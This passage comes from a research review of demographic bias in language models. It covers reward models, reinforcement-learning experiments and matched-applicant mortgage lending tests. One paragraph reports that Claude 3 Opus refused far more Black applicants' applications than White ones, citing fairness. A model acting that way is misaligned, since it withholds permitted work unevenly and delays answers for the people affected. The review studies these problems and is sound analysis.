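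Differences were larger when the topic was gender. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. People also disagreed a lot within each group. Agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

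Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. Every group supplied the same number of ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the resulting models. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised emotional awareness by about 4.6 points. Black participants gave higher marks to the original answers, so their ratings probably gave the models less to correct, and GPT-4o-mini's standard determined what counted as an improvement. The difference in emotional awareness therefore doesn't show that White participants are better judges of emotion.

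How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, while training on the majority vote for each answer reduced it by 16. This fits the earlier argument that majority votes discard information about disagreement.

These are the most direct experiments on annotator demographics, and they provide some evidence against transfer. The versions trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness, which those ratings didn't measure. If the effect of the annotators' gender didn't spread from toxicity to emotional awareness, it seems less likely to spread to lending. But training on toxicity ratings in general raised emotional awareness by about 7 points, so training on one quality can affect another. The two versions also differed by only 3.5 points in toxicity itself,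 so a weaker effect on another quality would be hard to detect.

No study appears to have varied annotators' demographics and then measured decisions about loans or admissions. Ali and colleagues come closest, but they measured only toxicity and emotional awareness.

### Dialect and self-description

Most research on this stage tests reward models that developers have already trained. Researchers change one feature of a text and measure how much the model's score for it changes.

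Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They used a set of rules to translate prompts and answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal above an answer revealing "1234" in the original, but scored the revealing answer higher in the translation.

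Mire and colleagues suggest that the models do worse partly because preference datasets contain little African American Language, which would be a case of noisy estimates from scarce data. The translation may also contribute, because its rules produce spellings such as "uploat" for "upload", and a reward model might give lower scores to text that looks full of typos. The researchers also compared the scores of matching texts in the two varieties. All 17 models scored the machine-translated dialect lower than the original. On human-written pairs, six models still scored the dialect significantly lower, but nine scored it significantly higher. The accuracy test included no human-written pairs, so it may also overstate the problem.

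A person's dialect can reveal their race even if they don't state it. If a lender's reward model scores text in that dialect less accurately, an audit that changes only the race stated on the form won't detect the problem.

Stating a group outright can have a much larger effect. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data, then added a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of an answer. One dataset consisted of paired comments from a Reddit legal advice forum, in which the comment with more upvotes counted as better. A Llama 2 reward model trained on it favoured an answer with "I am a woman" over the same answer without it 98.8% of the time, and over the same answer with "I am a man" 90% of the time. It favoured "I am black" over "I am white" 79% of the time.

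These percentages measure how often one version wins, not by how much. A bonus of a thousandth of a point would produce a 100% win rate if it applied to every answer. The size of the effect is clearer from how often the added sentence changes which answer the model prefers. Without additions, the model agreed with the upvotes 79% of the time. When the researchers added "I am a woman" to the worse answer only, agreement fell to 61%, so the added sentence sometimes outweighed real differences between the answers.

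Which group scored higher depended on the training data, so the results don't support a general rule about which group gains. Reward models trained on the Reddit forums scored "woman" higher than "man" and usually "black" higher than "white". They gave the lowest scores to answers with no self-description, perhaps because Reddit users upvote comments that draw on personal experience. Models trained on an Anthropic dataset of machine-written answers tended to score answers without a self-description higher, and they scored "white" higher than "black". The self-descriptions also refer to the person giving advice, whereas in a loan application the demographic group is that of the person asking.

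Kumar and colleagues also tried a remedy, training a reward model on extra copies of the data with random self-descriptions added to both answers, so that the descriptions carried no information about quality. The preferences between groups nearly vanished, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training with descriptions of race also reduced the model's sensitivity to descriptions of gender, though not as much as training with descriptions of gender did. This is a small piece of experimental evidence that training a model to treat groups fairly on one characteristic can partly carry over to another that the training didn't mention.

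Reward models that score images have similar problems. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the people in an image helped predict its score, and that the pattern resembled real-world demographics more than differences in image quality.

### Agreement with social groups

A reward model can also favour a group by matching its members' preferences more often. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbots' answers. For each group, they measured how often a reward model ranked two answers in the same order as the group's members. Across the nine models, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement averaged 11.6 percentage points for religion, 5.8 for ethnicity and 2.5 for gender.

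The ranking of these characteristics is less certain than it looks. When a characteristic has many groups, the gap between the highest and lowest tends to be large by chance alone, especially if some groups are small, and religion has many small groups. One model's 10.1-point gap for religion wasn't statistically significant, while another's 3.5-point gap for ethnicity was. The evidence is most consistent for ethnicity, where the differences were significant in all nine models, compared with four for gender. Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven distribution of annotators across the world explains the pattern, but they had no data on who annotated the reward models' training data.

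They also asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and had a reward model score the answers. Answers given as a non-religious person scored −6.33 on average, compared with −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. These scores reflect how GPT-4o portrays each group as well as the reward model's preferences, and Occhipinti and colleagues found that aligned models are unreliable at imitating groups.

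Li and colleagues then trained reward models to give different groups' answers equal scores. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the average agreement gap from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the model's score on the chat portion of RewardBench fell from 91.6 to 81.8. A reward model can equalise its scores by scoring every answer the same, so a smaller gap is useful only if the model still scores good answers above bad ones.

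*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with answers to American opinion surveys. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, which would be surprising if reward models simply reflected the views of well-educated technology workers. The method may partly explain this result. Elle converted each model's scores into a distribution of opinion across the possible answers, so a model that scores all the answers about equally will look most like the most divided group.

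On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, all seven reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people. That fits the pattern in the hiring study by Wang and colleagues, although a wrong answer on BBQ isn't the same as a lower chance of getting a job. Telling the reward models which group to represent did little to bring them closer to that group. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

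### Preference data or the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its biases could come from the preference data or from the earlier training. Kumar and colleagues checked this by asking the language models to choose between the same answers before any preference training. Each model had different biases. Flan-T5, for instance, strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, all of them favoured "woman" and "black", which suggests that the preference data had largely replaced the original biases.

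Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models can keep preferences from the base models they are built on. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while models built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The base models already showed the same difference.

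To test what caused the difference, the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. The difference shrank early in training, then leveled off. Removing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs, and even then both models still differed from Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

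The two results are compatible if preference data override a bias only where they contain a strong signal about it, which the fine-tuning experiments also suggested. Reddit upvotes may contain a lot of information about the value of personal experience, while few preference pairs bear on whether love is greater than freedom. How much preference data contain about disabled loan applicants is unknown, but it is probably little. A developer who collects judgments from a perfectly representative group could therefore still get a reward model with the base model's associations about disability. However, Christian and colleagues studied only values, not the treatment of demographic groups.

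### A reward model's effect on decisions

All these tests examine only the reward model. Demir, Shen and colleagues went further in an experiment at Meta, published in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026). To get a starting model with as little demographic bias as possible, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts free of demographic references. The resulting model treated groups much alike but wasn't very helpful.

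They then trained it by reinforcement learning against Skywork, a public reward model whose parameters they kept fixed. The prompts were ordinary requests for information and advice, in pairs that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. The researchers used only pairs for which this difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. The fine-tuning data, unlike these prompts, contained no demographic references.

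Before this training, Demir and colleagues tested the reward model itself. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept those that contained no words about race or gender. They scored each answer twice, once under each prompt in the pair. The answer was the same both times, so any difference in score came from the prompt.

| Extra reward under the white or male prompt | Race | Gender |
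|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Answers written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The numbers in the last two rows combine two bonuses. For race, their average is 0.24, a constant bonus for any answer to a prompt that mentions a white person. Half the difference between them is 0.09, a bonus for an answer paired with the prompt it was written for. For gender, the constant bonus is also about 0.24, and the bonus for matching the prompt is 0.15.

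The constant looks like the more serious bias, but it has no effect on this kind of training. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. It turns the reward r of answer i into a training signal

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the 16 answers to that prompt and s is their standard deviation. Adding 0.24 to all 16 rewards raises the average by 0.24 and leaves the standard deviation alone, so every A stays the same. The constant isn't even evidence of what annotators preferred. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula learns only from differences between answers to one prompt, so its scores for different prompts need not share a scale.

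The smaller bonus doesn't cancel. Take two equally good answers, one typical of those written for Black users and one typical of those written for white users, and give them rewards that match the measurements for race:

| | Answer typical for Black users | Answer typical for white users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions a Black person | 10.09 | 10.00 |
| Prompt mentions a white person | 10.24 | 10.33 |

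Every reward in the bottom row is higher, by 0.24 on average, but training never compares the rows. Within each row, the answer typical for that group gets a reward 0.09 higher than the other answer. Training therefore makes the first answer more common for Black users and the second more common for white users. A difference of 0.09 is small, since under the Bradley–Terry formula a judge would prefer the answer with the higher reward 52% of the time. But reinforcement learning can magnify small differences over many steps, and as the answers for the two groups diverge, the reward model has more differences to reward.

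After 1,000 training steps, the model was more helpful but treated demographic groups less equally. Demir and colleagues tested its decisions with DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured the difference between groups in the log odds of "yes", averaged over 70 scenarios. This gap grew during training, and ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a larger gap than any of the remedies they tried. It also ended with the lowest accuracy on questions where the correct answer was to treat the groups equally.

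General training in helpfulness can therefore change consequential decisions, even when none of it is about such decisions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing transfer, because the same model changed under controlled conditions. But the researchers never varied how a group was represented in the data. They used one reward model and didn't compare it with another trained on different annotators or different text. It is also unclear whether training on prompts that never mention race or gender would have had the same effect.

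The gap may have grown partly because of the problem of scale that complicates the hiring study, since it is measured in log odds and the model may just have become more decisive. But the model's written answers to the two groups also diverged, and three language models that judged them gave lower marks for consistency of advice, tone and assumed ability, which suggests that scale isn't the whole explanation. The judges gave mostly high marks, so they would often have agreed by chance, and they agreed only somewhat more often than that. However, the comparison averages over many answers.

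The reward measurements also do not predict which group gains. The reward model's preference for prompts about white and male applicants does not explain why those applicants did better, because it is the constant that cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared. The bonus for matching the prompt makes the answers differ, but it does not determine which group gets the better decision.

A developer could easily have missed the change. On BBQ, the model looked less biased after ordinary reinforcement learning than before it.

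### Four attempts to prevent the change

Demir and colleagues tried four changes to the training, all meant to keep the model treating the two groups alike as it became more helpful.

Response matching penalises the model whenever it would predict different next words for the two prompts in a pair. This worked well for yes-or-no decisions but much less well for written answers, which began alike and then diverged. In one example, the trained model gave savings advice to a white person and a Black person. Only the answer to the white person mentioned an employer's matching pension contributions and recommended paying off high-interest debt. The answer to the Black person recommended Black-led institutions and said that Black Americans were underrepresented in retirement saving. A single pair of answers can differ by chance, but the model had been trained to avoid such differences.

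Reward symmetrisation scores each answer under both prompts, swapping words such as "he" and "she" where necessary, and trains the model on the average of the two rewards. In the table of two answers, the averages are (10.09 + 10.24) / 2 and (10.00 + 10.33) / 2, which are both 10.165, so the bonus for matching the prompt disappears. But averaging doesn't penalise unequal scores. An answer with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one with rewards of 5 and 5. The trained model used fewer stereotypes but added whole paragraphs of commentary on race or gender that nobody asked for, possibly because such commentary scores well under both prompts.

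Reward expectation matching compares the average rewards of the answers to each prompt, μ and μ′, and adds the penalty

$$\frac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

Because of the constant, the white prompt would still have an average reward about 0.24 higher even if the model gave both groups identical answers. The penalty would then push the model to change answers that were already equal.

The fourth method, transformed reward expectation matching, corrects this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. For example, it compares the scores that answers written for men and answers written for women would get if a woman had asked, then repeats the comparison for a man. The constant applies to both sets, so it cancels. This method produced the best written answers, and its remaining faults were mostly unnecessary remarks about the person's group. Even so, the reward model scored answers written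 for a group 0.41 to 0.97 points above those written for the other group. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge would therefore prefer the group's own answer 60 to 73% of the time.

All four methods slowed the growth of the gap, but none restored the starting model's equal treatment of the groups. The models ended up about as helpful as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Reward symmetrisation should largely remove the bonus for matching the prompt, yet the gap on yes-or-no decisions still grew, so something else probably contributes, such as greater decisiveness or associations from the base model that had little effect until the model learned to give fuller answers.

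The remedies also helped less when the training was more varied. Demir and colleagues ran a second set of experiments that included prompts for which a person's group does matter, such as a request for notable female film-makers, and prompts that mention no person. They tested reward symmetrisation and the fourth method, applying them only to pairs that called for equal treatment. Both still improved the written answers, but the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew to the same level as with ordinary reinforcement learning. A bank that used such a model could give customers more even-handed advice about loans but be no fairer in approving them.

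## Matched-applicant tests in mortgage lending

Demir and colleagues measured loan approvals as one part of a broad benchmark. Other researchers have given language models mortgage applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's race. This method comes from experiments on employers. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, to which they randomly assigned either White-sounding names such as Emily or Greg or Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal. They reported in 2004 that the résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks, a gap that differences in skill couldn't explain because the names were random.

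A researcher can submit the same mortgage application to a language model twice, changing only the applicant's race, and compare the answers. The model keeps no memory between separate requests, so the first application can't affect its answer to the second, whereas an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) point out in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* that if a model always gives the same output for the same input, any difference between the two answers must come from the change in race.

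### Stated race on real applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, used 1,000 real applications that US lenders had reported for 2022 under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They gave each one to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as a short list of facts, including the loan amount, the property's value, and the applicant's income and debts. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers assigned scores of 640, 715 and 790. They also labeled the applicant as Black or White, which made six versions of each application. They asked the model whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

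A law-abiding lender would not write that line, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination by race, sex or age in any aspect of a credit transaction, as *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) explains. Bowen and colleagues included race because an explicit label should be easy for a model to ignore. They don't expect lenders to hand underwriting to an off-the-shelf language model, and treat mortgages as a test case for other uses in finance.

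They estimated the effect of race with a regression:

$$y = \beta_S S + \beta_B B + \phi_i + u$$

Here y is the recommendation (approval or interest rate), S is the credit score, B is 1 if the application lists the applicant as Black, and u is the error. φ is a separate constant for each of the 1,000 loans. It accounts for everything that stays the same across the six versions, so β_B compares Black and White applicants for the same loan.

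GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for about 87% of the Black applicants and 96% of the White ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It recommended refusal about three times as often for Black applicants. It also recommended interest rates that were, on average, 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Because the model could only answer in half-point steps, that gap is equivalent to raising the rate by one step for seven in ten Black applicants.

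Bowen and colleagues compare these effects with the effect of credit scores. The word "Black" raised an applicant's interest rate by as much as a drop of about 30 points in credit score. For approvals, the equivalent drop was 120 points, partly because credit scores had so little influence. A drop of 61 points lowered the approval rate by only 4.3 percentage points.

The gaps were widest for risky loans. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest gap was 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years. The approval gap also grew to about 15 percentage points for applicants whose debts were unusually high relative to their income. Approval gaps were smaller among strong applicants partly because the model approved nearly all of them. This doesn't explain why the interest gap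 also grew for riskier loans, since the model could still have recommended different rates for strong applicants.

The model recommended interest rates 12 basis points higher for applications labeled Hispanic than for those that gave no race, and 5 and 6 basis points lower for those labeled White and Asian, respectively. In a separate test, it approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and recommended interest rates 17 basis points higher for them. It showed no significant difference between men and women.

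### Eight models from 2024

Bowen and colleagues repeated the main test on seven other models. In this table, a negative approval gap means fewer approvals for Black applicants, and a positive interest gap means higher rates for them.

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Interest gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 version | −31.9 | +47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 version | −8.3 | +37 |
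| GPT-4 | +0.3 (not significant) | +9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −8.5 | +35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1.1 | +19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −9.8 | +24 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | none (approved everyone) | +7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | −0.3 (not significant) | +24 |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. An audit of approvals alone would have cleared three of them. More capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps, since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a much larger approval gap than the smaller Sonnet.

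Opus also answered almost all applications from White applicants but only 74% of those from Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts. Its refusals often included the explanation that lending decisions shouldn't depend on race. Both versions of each application stated a race, so a consistent objection would have applied to both. The model seems to have learned to apply a norm of fair treatment to only one group, although nobody has examined the training that produced this behavior. In a lender's system, this could make Black applicants wait longer for an answer.

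The researchers ran the main tests in April 2024, and developers have since replaced all eight models. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented the same headline numbers in January 2026, in slides for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, without adding newer models. No published mortgage test of this kind appears to cover the leading commercial models of late 2026. The evidence on somewhat newer models comes from small open ones and is mixed.

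### Names, cities and missing labels

Real applications usually contain weaker signs of race than an explicit label. Bowen and colleagues replaced the label with names that more than 80% of respondents to an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as White. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 1.3 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names than for those with White names, and the interest rates it recommended were 10 basis points higher. These gaps were 15% and 29% as large as the gaps when race was stated.

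They then dropped the names and gave the applicant's city, comparing the cities with the highest and lowest share of Black residents in each state. Rates were 6 basis points higher in the city with more Black residents, but approvals didn't differ significantly. The city was often a weak signal of race, since in twelve states the two cities' shares of Black residents differed by less than 5 percentage points. Names and cities can also suggest an applicant's wealth, so a model could respond to them for reasons other than race.

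The researchers also tested whether the model could infer race from financial details alone. They matched 1,000 approved loans with records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, to get real credit scores and later missed payments. When the prompt omitted race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers on average. Adjusting for credit score, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value reduced the gap to 5.5 basis points, which is not statistically significant. When the prompt stated the borrower's real race, the adjusted gap was 43 basis points. Omitting race therefore seems to work well if an application contains only numbers and a state, but it would work less well if the application included a covering letter.

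Bowen and colleagues also argue that the extra charge makes no commercial sense, because Black and White borrowers in this sample fell behind on payments at similar rates. The evidence for that is thin. About 10% of all borrowers fell behind, and the estimated difference between the groups has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a substantial difference could easily go undetected. The sample also includes only approved borrowers.

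### An instruction to use no bias

The researchers next began each question with a short instruction telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias in its decision. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest-rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law was less effective, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

This is a much better result than Sivakumar and colleagues got when they asked Llama for gender equality in their pronoun test. One possible reason is that a model can easily ignore a labeled line on a form, but it has to use the gendered word to answer a pronoun test. The instruction might therefore work less well with names and cities, where there is no single line to ignore. Bowen and colleagues tested it only with stated race.

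### Tracing race through a model's layers

Cook and Kazinnik studied five open models that were current in July 2024. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants whose finances resembled those of real ones, and asked each model what interest rate to offer. One prompt gave only a credit score and a sign of race. A fuller prompt added income, debts, the loan amount and the loan's size relative to the property's value. The sign of race was either a label or a university, which was Howard (historically Black) or Brigham Young (where fewer than 1% of students identify as Black).

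The table shows how many more basis points the models would charge the Black applicant.

| Model | Label, score only | Label, full application | University, score only | University, full application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59 | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 13 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 14 | 27 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | −13 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 24 | 12 |

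More financial detail shrank the gap for some models and widened it for others. Command R went from strongly favouring Black applicants to disfavouring them. With a race label and a full application, four of the five gaps exceeded the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study of human lenders found after similar adjustments. The university comparison isolates race less well than the label does, because Brigham Young is closely associated with the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and a model may respond to religion.

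Small changes to the prompt could also reverse the result. When Cook and Kazinnik told Mistral that it was a White loan officer and gave it only a score and a label, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more. When they told it that it was a Black loan officer, it charged them 37 basis points less. A measured gap therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

To see how race influenced the model's answers, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence with "white". They subtracted the model's internal activations for one set from those for the other and extracted the main pattern in the differences, which gave a race direction at each layer. In Mistral, the pattern was strong in the last few layers for both approvals and interest rates, and for interest rates it also appeared in very early layers. Naming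 either university produced a sharp peak in the same measure, which suggests that the model did link the universities with race.

They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this direction while the model processed an application. The average size of the gap fell by about 33% across models and prompts, and by around 70% in the best cases. For Mistral with a label and a full application, the gap fell from 14 basis points to 3.9. For the smaller Llama, it fell only from 6.5 to 6.1.

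These reductions are probably overstated. For each model and prompt, Cook and Kazinnik tried a range of multiples and kept the one that gave the smallest gap, apparently on the same applicants they used to report the result. The options included zero, meaning no adjustment, so the method could never appear to make the average gap worse. The best multiple varied in size and sign between models. The method also adjusts only one race's applications, so a lender would have to know each applicant's race and process the files differently because of it, which the law might not allow. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the race pattern inside these models affects the rates they recommend.

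### Equal approvals with different activations

In May 2026, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann published *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, which describes a test in which the models' decisions looked fair. They created 1,500 pairs of fictitious mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, and differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The main model was Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers blocked every answer except "A" for approve and "B" for deny.

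Gemma approved 27.27% of applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. It approved just the applicant with the White name in 12 of them and just the one with the Black name in 10. By a rough calculation, the data rule out an approval gap much above 0.7 percentage points against Black names. The margin between the model's scores for "A" and "B" didn't differ significantly by race either. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also treated the names equally.

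The names still changed the activations. To find out whether that change could affect a decision, Tripathy and Buckmann used activation steering, the technique behind Fuentes and Mueller's changes to hiring recommendations. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on both versions of each application and record the activations at every layer, just before the model answers.
2. At each layer, subtract the White-name activations from the Black-name ones and average the result over all pairs.
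3. Run the model on an application again. At one layer, add a multiple of that average difference to the activations, then let the remaining layers finish as usual.
4. Check whether the decision has changed.

In symbols, with h for the activations at a layer and N for the number of pairs, the average difference and the altered activations are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{Black}} - h_i^{\text{White}}\right), \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha\mu$$

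A positive α pushes the model towards the Black-name pattern and a negative α towards the White-name pattern. The researchers used α values with magnitudes of up to 40.

The researchers took 32 applications with White names that Gemma had approved and shifted the model's internal activations towards the pattern for Black names. In the middle layers, from about the 18th to the 24th of 48, the strongest shift turned almost every approval into a denial. Shifting approved applications with Black names the other way had much less effect, which is evidence against the idea that any large disturbance makes Gemma deny loans. In Qwen, by contrast, steering was most effective on applications with Black names. Steering gave no reliable result in Llama because the model stopped producing coherent answers.

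The steering was far stronger than the effect of changing a name. In the middle of Gemma, the average difference between the two groups was about 1% of the size of the activations, so steering at 40 times that difference shifted the activations by roughly 40%. Changing the name shifts them by only about 1%, and at that strength the approval rates were equal. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model suppresses its racial associations before it answers, but the natural difference may instead be too small to affect the answer, with no suppression involved.

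They also report that the racial difference grows from layer to layer, from near zero to about 1,200 units, before dropping to about 8 in the last layer. But the difference was about 1% of the activations both in the middle of the model and near the end, so most of the increase between those points comes from growth in the activations as a whole.

As a further check, the researchers used differences between pairs of names from the same racial group. These flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect isn't just a reaction to unfamiliar names. But the same-race differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produces a weaker intervention. Scaling all the differences to the same length first would make the comparison fairer.

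The opposite results in Gemma and Qwen are better explained by associations that depend on each model's own training than by a single prejudice that every model absorbs from the same culture. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that they could fairly easily make Gemma biased on purpose, which they attribute to the hidden differences. A lender that tests a model once, under one prompt, therefore can't assume that the model will stay fair after someone changes it.

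### Neighbourhoods and reasons for denial

The newest of these tests, reported in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026), did find gaps in decisions. The researchers used 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied in five US states, each from a neighbourhood with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each application that kept the applicant's finances but replaced the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly White area with similar incomes in the same metropolitan region.

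On average, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters denied the minority-area version 12.0 percentage points more often. The gap was 8.8 points for a Llama model adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 0.6 for Mistral. Llama 3.1 also had the largest single gap, 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

Mistral's decisions were nearly equal for the minority-area and White-area versions of applications, but its reasons for denial differed. The models had to choose from the nine standard reasons that US lenders report, such as too much debt or an incomplete application. When Mistral denied both versions of an application in the comparison for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the White-area ones. A rejected applicant can do little with "other", and US rules require lenders to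 give specific reasons. The finance version of Llama cited credit history more often in minority areas, even though the prompt contained no credit information.

Instructions to be fair narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general request for fairness raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8. Across the four models, "other" also became a more common reason for denying minority-area applicants in particular. These results suggest that the success of "use no bias" with GPT-4 Turbo was specific to that model and that kind of label.

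The gaps in this study are probably larger than a lender would see. The prompts lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Lenders had denied all the real applications used in the study, so these probably included many weak or borderline cases. Agarwal and colleagues also put the prompts in a chat format that the models weren't trained on, which could have weakened the fairness instructions.

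### Why some tests find a gap and others don't

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 appears in three of the four studies, so its results show how much depends on the design:

| Sign of race | Study | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label, with credit score only | Cook and Kazinnik | 59 basis points more for Black applicants |
| Label, with full application | Cook and Kazinnik | 5 basis points more |
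| Name | Tripathy and Buckmann | No gap in approvals |
| Minority share of neighbourhood | Agarwal and colleagues | 12.0 points more denials |

The way a test reveals race clearly affects the result. The best evidence comes from Bowen and colleagues, who kept the model and the loans fixed and found that names had less than a third of the effect of racial labels. The percentage of minority residents describes the area rather than the applicant, but it is still an explicit racial statistic, which may be why it affected Llama's responses when names did not.

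The amount of financial information probably matters as well. Tripathy and Buckmann gave their models a credit score, and Agarwal and colleagues did not. A model with little financial information may rely on whatever else is in the prompt, as in the theory of statistical discrimination. But fuller applications widened the gap for the larger Llama model, so this isn't a general rule.

Newer models may also be fairer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's approval gap shrank by about three-quarters between its 2023 and 2024 versions. But model age can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 passed one test and failed another. The apparent conflict over names is small, because GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 1.3 points and Gemma's gap of 0.13 points are only about two standard errors apart.

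Forcing a model to choose between two letters prevents refusals like those of Claude 3 Opus, but it can hide differences that an interest rate would reveal. In Bowen and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-4 showed equal approvals but unequal interest rates. The margin behind Gemma's choice was also equal, so the format probably didn't conceal a bias in approvals, though Gemma was not asked to set an interest rate.

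### Training text as an explanation

The researchers often attribute these gaps to training data. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the GPT-4 Turbo study, suggested that models learn from text that includes a history of racial disparities in lending. Cook and Kazinnik consider both prejudiced writing and statistical links between race and credit as possible causes, and say they cannot cleanly tell which is responsible.

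None of the four studies changed any training data, so the explanation remains a conjecture. It is reasonable, because Nadkarni and colleagues changed a model's gender bias by editing its training text. But a matched-applicant test can't show whether a bias came from web text, preference judgments or a developer's safety examples. Comparing models before and after alignment training doesn't help either. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the base version of Gemma 3 approved every application regardless of credit risk.

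Even if the conjecture is right, the gaps might not result from transfer, because the models could be reproducing patterns in training text about past mortgage discrimination. Large training collections contain text about mortgages and many other subjects, and these tests can't separate the effects of the mortgage text from those of the rest.

The results also conflict with those from hiring. When Wang and colleagues stated a candidate's race on a résumé, aligned models slightly favoured Black candidates, whereas most of the models in the mortgage tests charged Black applicants more. If training gave a model one general bias for or against a group, both effects should be in the same direction. However, the hiring study used mostly newer models, and nobody seems to have given the same models both tasks. Doing so would be inexpensive and would show whether the results differ because of the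 type of decision or because of the models.

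## Matched-applicant tests in admissions, education and other decisions

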